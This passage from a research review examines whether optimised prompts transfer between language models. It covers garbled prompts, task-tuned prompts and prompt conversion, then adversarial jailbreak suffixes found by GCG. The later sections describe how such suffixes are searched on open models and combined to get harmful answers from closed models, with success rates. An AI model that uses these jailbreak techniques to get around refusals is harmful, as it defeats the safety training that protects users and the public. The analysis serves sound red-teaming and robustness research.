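On the invented facts, the two source models used in the search benefited most, closing 93% of the gap. On maths they closed only 26%, less than the models that had played no part in the search. Llama-3-70B answered 75% of the garbled maths problems correctly, and Vicuna-7B only 20%. A general ability to make sense of damaged text would explain the maths results better than a code peculiar to the source models, because such a code should have helped those models most.

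Duan and colleagues also trained base models on a set of 1,000 instructions and answers in which they had garbled the instructions. Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% on a mix of benchmarks after this training, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 62.7% after training on random tokens. The garbled instructions therefore kept much of the useful information in the originals.

### A shared code or leftover words

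The transfer of unreadable prompts has two competing explanations. Separately trained models might share a hidden code, so that strings with no meaning to people have the same meaning to all of them. Or the strings might transfer because they still contain readable words and the rest is noise.

The garbled passages did much better than the shuffled baseline, so leftover words in random order are not enough to explain their performance. But the search could have improved on random order by putting related words back together, which wouldn't require a hidden code. Duan and colleagues tried the most direct test, barring the original tokens from both the starting text and the search, and the results were significantly worse. They acknowledge that their garbled passages inevitably contain words from the originals.

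They also tested the opposite idea, that keywords alone would work as well as the garbled text. They kept only the 70% of tokens in each maths problem that most affected a model's output. Accuracy on four models was then between 12% and 25%, compared with 41% to 75% for the garbled versions. This is weak evidence about whether the garbled versions work through their readable words, because the shortened problems had lost essential information. The starfish problem, for example, no longer contained the number 14, which no model could recover.

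Cold-start twins are more informative because they begin with no words from the original. Melamed and colleagues' cold-start twin for "When were atomic weapons first used?" contains "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and most of the Russian word for "used". The twin for "How can cities become more eco-friendly?" contains "ways", "city" and "clean". The search found these words by itself. They are ordinary words with the right meanings, which any model trained on text from the web would have learned. Strange characters seem to be unnecessary. When the researchers removed nearly half of the vocabulary, keeping only tokens that occur in English text, the twins matched the originals about as well as before.

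In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina and colleagues generated ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia had. They then deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. Of 208 prompts, 73% could lose at least one token. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained. Part of the gibberish was therefore padding, probably because the search had to produce ten tokens even when fewer would have worked.

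The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. One prompt ended with "Return onto Broadway where Gardens Airport coincide", and the model continued "with the Garden State Parkway". Changing a word could change the output in an understandable way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in another prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The prompts also depended on token order. Shuffling every token except the last nearly always destroyed the continuation, both for these prompts and for the shortened human-written passages.

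The researchers also checked whether people could recognise the important tokens. They counted how many of 10,000 common tokens could replace each token without changing the continuation. A token with few substitutes must carry specific information. The four researchers then read 1,971 tokens and labelled each as important or unimportant. The tokens they labelled important had a median of two substitutes. For the others, the paper's text gives a median of 15 and its table gives 35. Either way, their labels matched the model's behaviour fairly well. However, they could see the continuation while labelling, so the test shows that people can make sense of these prompts afterwards, but not that they could predict what a prompt would do.

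Melamed and colleagues, however, argue that even the garbled tokens matter. When they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word, a model's output distribution generally changed more for twins than for natural prompts. This is compatible with Rakotonirina and colleagues' result, because they checked the single most likely continuation, which can stay the same even when a swap shifts many probabilities. The placeholder is also an unusual token, so inserting it may disrupt the output more than deleting the original token would.

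### How models process unreadable prompts

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made unreadable twins of natural prompts on 17 open-weight models of up to 3 billion parameters, and on a small model they trained on children's stories with a whole-word vocabulary. In the two models whose training text they could examine, the twins used rarer tokens than natural prompts did. The researchers suggest that a model may have learned less about rare tokens, and that such tokens might give the search a stronger signal. This would hurt transfer, since another model may have learned something different about the same rare token, but they did not test this.

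The whole-word model makes the twins easier to read. For a sentence in which Bob shows people a picture he has just printed, the twin includes "display", "colours", "page" and "show", along with many words with no obvious connection. The most influential token was the exclamation mark at the end. Across the models, the most influential token was most often punctuation, in natural prompts as well as in twins.

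A simple classifier could distinguish twins from natural prompts with high accuracy using a small number of the model's internal activations. In chat models, the internal predictions for a twin and its original started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. But the features that distinguish twins from natural prompts may not be what makes twins work. In most layers, when the researchers set the most distinctive activations to zero, this impaired twins no more than natural prompts.

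Kervadec and colleagues, whose measurements of overlapping activations appear above, also examined what the distinctive units respond to. Units typical of human-written prompts responded to ordinary words such as "why" and "noticed". In the smaller of their two models, units typical of AutoPrompt's prompts responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". The researchers suggest that this unusual processing arises from the interaction between a common model design and training data that many models partly share. If so, it could explain why unreadable prompts transfer. When the researchers ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of one model, the resulting prompts scored 0% in nearly all cases, so the effect depends on training, not on the design alone.

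This is weak evidence for a shared code. Only four units in each model met the criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt's prompts. In the larger model, those units responded to more ordinary words, and human and machine prompts activated more of the same units. The difference between the two kinds of prompt may therefore shrink as models grow. More importantly, neither study examined how a transferred prompt is processed in both its source and target models. If the two models shared a code, that comparison would reveal it, but Melamed, McCabe and Huang leave it to future work.

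### Tests on models of 2026

The models in these transfer tests are now old, and newer ones can read some very strange text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instructed models to condense documents for other models, without regard for human readers. The condensed text mixes abbreviations, symbols, emoji and words from several languages. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is, was 14 to 22 times that of the originals across eight open-weight models. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the condensed text than from the original, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate.

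Models wrote these texts by following instructions rather than through a search, so the results show whether one model can use another's unreadable text but don't test optimised prompts. Success depended mostly on which model had written the text. DeepSeek's model answered 94% of 214 reading questions correctly from the full documents. It scored 90% from text condensed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude, but 79% from its own and 70% from Kimi's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the format is "not a fully universal code". GPT-5.4 also tended to condense less than the others, so its texts may have worked well for other models because they kept more of the original. The emoji, symbols and foreign words all have public meanings that a model could learn from the web.

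Some prompts work without any apparent connection to the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable instructions about tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that mentioned the subject of the questions. With these irrelevant prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven general-purpose prompting methods. If models shared many hidden associations, such prompts should transfer well. Batorski and colleagues' transfer tests led them to conclude that the effects are specific to particular combinations of model and benchmark. (The dependence on the benchmark can't be strict, since a single irrelevant prompt used for all seven averaged 73.3% on the same model.)

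*Model Hypnosis* (2026) found more transfer from a different kind of irrelevant text. The paper combined many readable cues, involving animals, phrasing or data formatting, to push a model's output in a chosen direction. Among 16 models that do not reason step by step before answering, cues chosen on one model pushed most of the others in the same direction, especially models from the same family. Shared meaning can't easily explain this, so models probably have some less obvious associations in common. But a cue with no real effect would match the original direction about half the time, and even a real effect may be too weak to change the target model's answer.

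## Readable prompts tuned for task accuracy

Most people who optimise prompts today want a model to answer more questions correctly or write code that passes more tests. The resulting prompts are usually in plain English and contain advice about the task, rules for the answer and sometimes solved examples. How well they transfer varies widely between pairs of models, though one might expect them to transfer much better than gibberish because any capable model can follow them.

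Doubts about whether readable prompts transfer predate most of the optimisers. Lu and colleagues (2022) studied prompts made of solved examples and found that the order of the examples could determine whether a prompt worked. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), one fixed order scored 88.7% on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. Lu and colleagues also ranked prompts by their scores on a model with 2.7 billion parameters and on one with 175 billion, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05.

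### Tuning prompts for chess puzzles

The chess benchmark by Lesort and colleagues, cited earlier, tests transfer between recent models. It contains 1,118 puzzles from Lichess, half used to search for prompts and half to test them. The model receives a position as text with a list of legal moves, and must reply with the best move. Solutions are one to five moves long, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every move matches. A reply in the wrong format counts as an error.

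Every model started with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers then ran six optimisers from DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models. COPRO rewrites the instruction using only scores. BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch keep the instruction and add solved puzzles to the prompt. MIPROv2 and SIMBA can both rewrite the instruction and add solved puzzles, while GEPA, described earlier, revises the prompt in response to written feedback. When a method needed a model to propose new text, the researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55.40% of the test puzzles. Gemini therefore wrote the proposed text for all the models, and their prompts differed because each model's own scores determined which prompts were kept.

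The table shows the best result for each model, averaged over three runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimised prompts | Native gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | 5.90% (SIMBA) | 0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | 9.30% (GEPA) | 2.03* |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | 10.44% (GEPA) | 1.97* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | 12.28% (GEPA) | 0.65 |
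| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | 16.28% (GEPA) | 1.79* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | 33.87% (SIMBA) | 7.57* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | 31.48% (GEPA) | −0.24 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | 32.74% (SIMBA) | 0.84 |

Half of the models gained nothing significant from any optimiser, and 21 of the 141 optimisation runs returned the starting prompt unchanged. These figures slightly overstate the gains because they show the best of up to six methods, chosen by their results on the test puzzles. Most native gains are too small to give reliable retained gains, so the transfer results below are in percentage points.

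### How the chess prompts transferred

For the transfer test, Lesort and colleagues took the prompt with the best single run from each model except Luna, whose best prompt was the one it started with. They tried each of these seven prompts on the seven other models, which gave 49 pairs. Average accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest native gain but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt from Jev, the second-weakest model, improved all seven others by 0.18 to 3.10 points. The largest improvement was on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the earlier example of a 173% retained gain.

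Many of the changes are tiny. The test has 559 puzzles, each worth 0.18 points, so the smallest gain from Jev's prompt amounts to one extra puzzle per run and the largest to about 17. Scores also vary when a model repeats the test with the same prompt. Muse Spark's starting score had a standard deviation of 1.49 points, or about eight puzzles, so a change of one or two puzzles on that model is well within normal variation.

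Lesort and colleagues compared three runs with each borrowed prompt to three runs with the starting prompt, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. By this test, Qwen, Jev, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek each gained significantly from at least one borrowed prompt. The three strongest targets, Flash Lite, Luna and Muse Spark, did not. There are several reasons for caution:

- Across 49 comparisons, two or three would look significant by chance even if no prompt had any effect.
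- The test looked only for improvements, so it cannot show which of the 16 losses were real.
- Claude Haiku gave identical answers in every run, which left no variation to test against. The researchers counted any change on that model as significant, even a single puzzle.
- All runs used the same 559 puzzles, which had also served to select the source prompts. A significant gain should therefore recur on these puzzles, but may not on new ones.

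If the borrowed prompts had no effect, about half of the 47 changes would be gains. There were 31 gains, more than expected by chance, but seven of them came from Jev's prompt. Without it, 24 pairs improved and 16 got worse, which is closer to an even split. Jev's prompt was widely useful, but the evidence that the other six helped on balance is weak.

Jev's prompt may have transferred well because Jev picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. It can't make formatting errors, so the search could reward only advice that led to better moves. Flash Lite, by contrast, gave an illegal or unreadable move in 4.9% of its starting replies, and part of its large native gain could have come from fixing this. Another possibility is that the good advice in Jev's prompt owed more to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote it, than to Jev. Both explanations could be true, and one successful prompt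 isn't enough to separate them.

### From a mid-sized model to a larger one

Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, found a clearer gain on the model the prompts were tuned for, but similarly uncertain transfer to other models. They trained a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, Flash had to find the first mistake in a series of reasoning steps about nested brackets. The best prompts instructed it to distrust the steps, work through the brackets independently and compare the results.

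| Model | Starting prompt | Prompt tuned on Flash | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (source) | 63.0% | 91.0% | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 80.0% | 7.5 |

Sayana and colleagues think the gain on Pro suggests that the prompt contains general logical methods rather than tricks specific to Flash. They suggest that Flash-lite gained less because it was too weak to carry out those methods. But the test had fewer than 50 problems, so Pro gained about three problems and Flash-lite about two.

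The comparison between Pro and Flash also suggests that much of the tuned prompt's benefit was probably specific to Flash. Pro scored higher than Flash with the starting prompt but 11 points lower with the tuned one. If the tuned prompt simply described a good way to solve the problem, Pro should have been able to follow it at least as well as Flash. However, nobody tuned a prompt for Pro to find out how much it could have gained.

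### Shortened prompts

An optimiser can also shorten a prompt to only what its source model needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* started from a 1,749-character prompt with solved examples of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A program deleted one piece at a time and kept each deletion if the model's output still matched its output with the full prompt. Across six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, this removed 65% of the characters on average.

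The researchers then ran each model's shortened prompt on the other five models. When the models always chose the most likely token, 22 of 30 pairs produced usable output, which agreed with the full-prompt output by 78.1% on average. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment with some randomness in the choice of tokens, 28 of 30 pairs produced usable output, with 75.1% agreement.

The shortest prompts tended to transfer worst. Gemma-2-9B's prompt of about 90 tokens averaged 96.7% on the other models. Llama-3.3-70B shortened its prompt to about 29 tokens, and that prompt averaged less than 50% on the others (the paper gives both 49% and 43%). Qwen-2.5-32B's 63-token prompt produced no usable output on any other model, but its 97-token prompt from the second experiment averaged 93.4%.

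Length can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's 29-token prompt produced usable output on four of the five other models and Qwen's 63-token prompt on none. It also matters which parts the search deletes. For example, the source model may produce the right output format without a reminder, while another model may not. Because the search checked its deletions on only two test requests, it could easily have removed text needed for other requests and other models.

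A gentler kind of compression may help transfer. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, a method that revises a prompt using both correct and incorrect answers. After five failed revisions in a row, a language model shortens the prompt by merging repeated points and replacing narrow rules with more general ones. Shi and colleagues report that prompts tuned this way on DeepSeek-V3 transfer better than those from rival optimisers. This compares borrowed prompts with each other, so it doesn't establish how much of the native gain survives. Still, the idea is sensible, because GRACE removes details that apply to only a few training questions, while the deletion method removes anything the source model can do without, even if it might be useful to another model.

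### Which parts of a prompt travel

Optimised prompts may contain facts and advice about the task, instructions about the format of the answer, solved examples, and corrections for mistakes that one model tends to make. These kinds of content overlap, and most experiments transfer the whole prompt at once. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these categories.

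Their task was to sort the messages in a busy group chat into separate conversations. They used GEPA to tune the prompt for Qwen3.5-9B, changing the written task instruction, the layout of the chat (such as how it grouped messages and listed participants), or both. They did this for four versions of the task, which differed in how the model assigned messages and how much of the chat it could read.

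On Qwen, the source model, tuning only the layout improved the average score in all four versions, while tuning only the instruction did not always help. On Gemma-4-12B, the tuned instructions beat the starting prompt in three versions. In the fourth, the search on Qwen had found no better instruction, so there was nothing to transfer. The tuned layouts, which had helped Qwen most, did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma in most versions.

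The tuned instructions tell the model to check whether two speakers have already been talking to each other, and not to rely only on shared keywords or on how close together messages appear. This is good advice for anyone sorting a chat, whereas there is less reason to expect different models to favour the same layout. The study covers only one pair of models and one optimisation run per setting. It also did not fully separate instructions from layout, because at least one tuned layout included brief instructions.

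*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports the same division on a much larger workload of 128,000 labelled items of text and images. Instructions about meaning transferred reliably across several model families, but rules that enforce an output structure, and formatting specific to one provider, needed adjustment. Some of these differences are built into the models' interfaces. For instance, Llama 3 has a special message type for tool calls that GPT models lack.

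Task advice that transfers well between models may still add little, because it may repeat what a strong model has already learned. It can also be specific to the test it was tuned on. Lesort and colleagues had three of the models play short games against the chess program Stockfish, and the prompts tuned on puzzles did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves. Advice on finding a winning tactic is less useful in a balanced position that has no such tactic.

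The effect of solved examples seems to depend more on the model. BootstrapFewShot, which only adds examples, raised Flash Lite's chess score from 26.30% to 32.38% but lowered Luna's from 31.72% to 23.20%. The same kind of content can therefore help one model and hurt another, although this was not a test of transfer because each model had its own set of examples. The examples gave a position and a move with no reasoning in between. Flash Lite's normal replies were about that short, at 14 tokens, while Luna's were about 1,500 tokens. Perhaps the examples led Luna to reason less, though Lesort and colleagues did not test this. Examples made up about 78% of the length of SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite, which might help explain why prompts tuned for that model transferred poorly.

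Corrections for one model's mistakes are the least likely to transfer, since they only help a model that makes the same mistakes. Chlenski and colleagues give this explanation for their results with 11 models, in which borrowed system prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. A correction can also be redundant. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) used a small Claude model to tune the code that surrounds a language model, including its prompts and any checks on its answers. On a score that combined accuracy, safety and token use, the tuned code beat rival methods on eight of 12 target models. On three of the others, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, short prompts from DSPy did better. These models reason at length before they answer, so extra steps designed for a smaller model may have done more harm than good.

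### Tuning again on the new model

The obvious remedy for a prompt that transfers badly is to optimise it again on the target model. The chess study suggests that this can be cheap, as its optimisation and evaluation runs together cost about $800, or less than $6 per optimisation run. Harder tasks need more computation, and Takada and colleagues allowed 100,000 model calls per run.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptBridge* that re-tuning doesn't always work. They tuned prompts for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on five coding benchmarks, and the table shows the average share of problems solved. Their own method, MAP-RPE, resembles GEPA but also scores features of the code, such as whether it is valid and safe.

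| Target model | Default prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | MAP-RPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 58.5% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 52.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

MIPROv2 made both models worse on average, mainly because of one benchmark, on which o4-mini fell from 79.1% to 16.0%. It is therefore worth comparing a re-tuned prompt with the old one before using it. The measured gains may be somewhat too large, because MIPROv2 and GEPA tuned their prompts on 50 questions from each test benchmark.

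Borrowed prompts are worth including in that comparison because DeepSeek's best chess score came from Jev's prompt rather than from any search on DeepSeek itself. A new search could reasonably start from several models' prompts. Separating advice from formatting may also reduce the work. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* keeps the parts about meaning fixed and searches only over the structure and formatting. The resulting prompts matched those of human experts with 97% less manual work, but this doesn't show whether the partial search does as well as tuning the whole prompt.

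A smaller model may be able to choose between ordinary prompts for someone who cannot afford a search on a large one. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes preferred similar templates for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they used a smaller model to select templates for a larger one. The near-zero correlation that Lu and colleagues found was for the order of a set of examples, not the choice of template. Models could agree on which question is clearly worded and still react differently to the order of examples.

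### Optimising for several models at once

In the AutoPrompt experiments described earlier, searching with two models at once improved transfer for some pairs but lowered accuracy on the original source model. This approach is largely untested for readable prompts. Wang and colleagues say that designing prompts that work across model families is underexplored, and they cite only the AutoPrompt study as an attempt.

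The approach would suit a company that runs the same prompt on several models or switches automatically when one is unavailable, but it requires testing every candidate prompt on every model. If a formatting rule helps one model and harms another, the chosen prompt may also be a compromise that is best for neither.

### Converting a prompt for another model

PromptBridge tries to avoid a new search for every task by learning how prompts for one model differ from prompts for another. Wang and colleagues call the underlying problem "model drifting". They define it as the difference between the target's score with the source's best prompt and its score with its own best prompt. The method works in three steps:

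1. Take a set of practice tasks (54 in the experiments) and optimise a prompt for each task on both the source and the target.
2. Give the pairs of prompts to GPT-5, which writes a summary of how the target's prompts tend to differ from the source's.
3. For a new task, give GPT-5 the source's prompt and this summary, and have it write a version for the target.

The third step needs no test questions from the new task. The first step is expensive, so the method makes sense mainly for someone with many prompts to move between the same two models.

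Wang and colleagues tested it on five coding benchmarks with GPT-4o as the source model. The table compares the unchanged prompt with a converted one, and with a simpler alternative in which GPT-5 improved the prompt knowing only the target model's name. The figures are averages over the five benchmarks, some calculated from the individual scores.

| Target model | Unchanged prompt | Simple rewrite by GPT-5 | PromptBridge |
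|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 38.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 29.8% |

PromptBridge improved on the unchanged prompt for every target. On o3 it achieved almost 90% of the gain from tuning directly with MAP-RPE, and on o4-mini it did better than direct tuning. Its advantage over the simple rewrite, a stronger baseline, was clear on o3, two or three points on three other models, and little or nothing on the last two. Part of its benefit therefore came from having GPT-5 improve the prompt, which doesn't require learning anything about how models differ.

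These experiments don't measure the loss from moving an optimised prompt, because the GPT-4o prompt was a default that nobody had tuned for GPT-4o. The same problem may affect the paper's main illustration of model drifting. On a set of coding problems, Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.70% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.47% with its own. But the paper also gives 68.70% as Llama's score with the default prompt. If both figures are right, Llama did no better or worse with GPT-5's tuned prompt than with the default.

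A test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, used an optimised prompt. Tuning raised o4-mini's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. The tuned prompt also helped two other models slightly, raising o3 from 32.0% to 33.4% and Llama-3.1-70B from 6.6% to 7.6%. Converting the prompt raised the scores further, to 46.0% for o3 and 8.8% for Llama. The paper's headline figure for o3's improvement over the unconverted prompt is 27.39%, but its formula gives 37.7%. The reported figure seems to come from dividing by the new score instead of the old one.

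Converting a prompt can also lower accuracy. In a system where four agents worked together on coding problems, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-70B in the planning agent only. The system solved 92.1% of the problems with the original planning prompt and 87.2% with the converted one.

It is also unclear how closely a converted prompt is tailored to its target model. The o3 version of the coding prompt begins "You are the o3 model", but most of what follows would suit any model taking the same tests. The instructions are to use the exact function names in the problem, write no explanation outside the code, print nothing, and handle empty inputs and ties carefully. Running that prompt on GPT-4o and a few unrelated models would show whether PromptBridge had adapted it to o3 or had mostly improved it for coding benchmarks.

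## Adversarial suffixes and the claim that they are universal

The boldest claims about transfer concern prompts that make models misbehave. Wallace and colleagues, whose gradient search is described above, called their error-causing strings universal because one string worked on almost any input. The term did not refer to transfer between models, though they also tested the strings on a few other models.

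Wallace and colleagues tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the right answer was yes, two models were correct about 89% of the time, but adding the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut this to below 0.2%. The researchers had found the word using only those two models, yet it also cut a third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%. All three models were trained on the same set of sentence pairs, and the effective words matched known biases in that set. Transfer was less consistent when models answered questions about a passage. One string made the source model give a preselected false answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, but it worked on only 4.2% to 21.9% of them with three other models.

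### Suffixes that worked on closed models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, the suffix search described earlier, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They called a suffix "universal" if it works on many requests and "transferable" if it works on other models.

The researchers ran the search on two sizes of Vicuna with 25 harmful requests, so a suffix had to work on many requests and on both models to score well. Two runs produced one suffix each, and a third suffix came from a search that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chat model. The researchers then tried the suffixes on five closed models with 388 new requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

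| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with a handwritten nudge to agree | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

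For the last row, the researchers joined the three suffixes into a fourth and counted a request as a success if any of the four worked. This step produced much of the paper's most striking result, raising the success rate from 47.4% to 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 36.1% to 66.0% on PaLM 2. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.) The attack almost always failed on Claude 2, where it succeeded on 2.1% of requests, or about eight out of 388.

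PaLM 2 also had more chances to fail than the other models. Its answers varied between attempts, so Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. With eight tries, a 36.1% success rate could reflect only about a 5% chance per answer.

An attack counted as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which sometimes required human judgement. Even with these qualifications, the single suffixes clearly transferred. The Vicuna suffixes were optimised without GPT-4, yet the better one worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 8.0% for the requests alone.

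Success rates were even higher on open models, and close to 100% on several that were not used in the search. Some of these models were easy to attack. On Pythia-12B, the handwritten nudge also succeeded nearly every time, so the suffix could improve the rate very little.

Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image models had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. They proposed testing this explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. They did try suffixes from models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and these suffixes had the highest average success across a group of closed models, but that average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

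A search may fit its source models too closely. In tests, success on closed models rose during the first half of a search and then fell, although the suffix kept improving slightly on the source models.

### Thirteen open models

Many readers took these results to mean that a suffix found on one model would work on almost any other. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They repeated the search three times, independently, on each of three sets of source models from the earlier study, which gave nine suffixes. The sets were the smaller Vicuna alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos.

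They measured the change in attack success rate. They took the share of 25 requests that a model answered harmfully with the suffix, subtracted the share it answered harmfully without one, and counted any negative result as zero. They had used the same 25 requests in the search, which should have made success easier.

Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only sets worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B. The mean change was exactly zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta.

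A second experiment used safety-trained models as sources. The six models in the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families had all been trained with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better responses over worse ones. Meade and colleagues searched for suffixes on each model separately and on the two models in each family together. No suffix transferred to either size of Llama 2 unless the search had included that model. Even the two sizes of Llama 2 did not reliably share suffixes.

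The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on results from closed models because a company may have blocked known attacks, and outsiders can't see what filters or hidden instructions it has added.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

An error in reproducing the original method is an unlikely explanation, because Meade and colleagues got success rates similar to or higher than the first paper's when they used its requests and scoring on four open models. The two main experiments differ in several other ways.

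Meade and colleagues scored responses differently from the earlier study. According to them, that study looked for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counted an attack as successful if none appeared. They instead used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, as the judge. They also used a more varied set of requests, because many in the original collection were near-duplicates (25 of them contained the word "bomb").

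Measured transfer also depends on the choice of target models. Zou and colleagues included Llama-2-7B-Chat, but several of their other open targets were much easier to attack. Nearly half of the targets in the later study had been trained with preference optimisation, and transfer to these models was worst.

The studies also summarise repeated attempts differently. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the success rate of the best of three suffixes, and the share of requests on which at least one of them worked. Meade and colleagues reported the mean success rate of three suffixes. If one suffix works on 60% of requests and the other two fail completely, the best rate is 60% and the mean is 20%. The best rate matters to an attacker who can try several suffixes, but the mean is needed to judge whether a typical suffix transfers.

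Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates fail for this kind of reason. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. More data would not fix the comparison, because the two rates measure different things.

The number of runs matters because the search is erratic. Zou and colleagues reported that one suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of new requests to that model. When Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with three suffixes, the results varied widely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on one small Gemma model, and these also ranged from weak to strong. Three suffixes per set of source models can therefore show that transfer is unreliable,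 but not how good the best suffixes can be.

### How much the failures show

We can't learn much about transfer from a suffix that barely works on its source model. The three suffixes optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's success rate by an average of 4.0 points, and two of them produced no harmful responses, so the third must have worked on about three of the 25 requests. When these suffixes fail on Llama2-7B-Chat, it is probably because the search had not found a good attack. The lack of transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2 is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, at least from the larger model to the smaller.

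This objection doesn't apply to the suffixes optimised on Vicuna. Meade and colleagues closely matched the earlier success rates on Vicuna-7B itself, where the attack worked on nearly every request. Those suffixes still had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta.

Counting negative changes as zero doesn't explain those three results either. None of the three models gave a harmful response to the test requests without a suffix, so the change could not have been negative. A mean of zero implies that all nine suffixes failed on all 25 requests for each model. On other models, the rule could make transfer look better than it was. Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful responses to 32% of the requests without a suffix. If one suffix lowered this rate by 12 percentage points and another raised it by 12, the true average change would be zero, but the reported average would be six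 points.

Meade and colleagues argued that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that work on most other models, not that no suffix could ever transfer to a preference-trained model. The version of the paper published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025 changed its description of the suffixes from "not universal" to "not consistently transferable", which fits the evidence better. Some suffixes were fairly universal in the original sense of working on many requests. Those that succeeded on models such as Vicuna also worked on new requests from five collections, including requests about subjects absent from the search.

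### Learning to refuse from examples or from preferences

Meade and colleagues found a large difference between two ways of teaching a model to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, while preference optimisation trains it on comparisons between responses. One form of preference optimisation, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model to predict which responses people prefer and uses those predictions to reward the first. Another form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

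A model trained to imitate a safe model's responses can look just as safe in ordinary tests but be less resistant to attack. In one experiment, researchers took the base version of Llama2-7B, which had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on responses from Llama2-7B-Chat. Across five collections of requests without suffixes, the copy answered 0.2% harmfully, compared with 0.0% for Llama2-7B-Chat. But suffixes optimised on the copy succeeded much sooner and more often than suffixes optimised on Llama2-7B-Chat.

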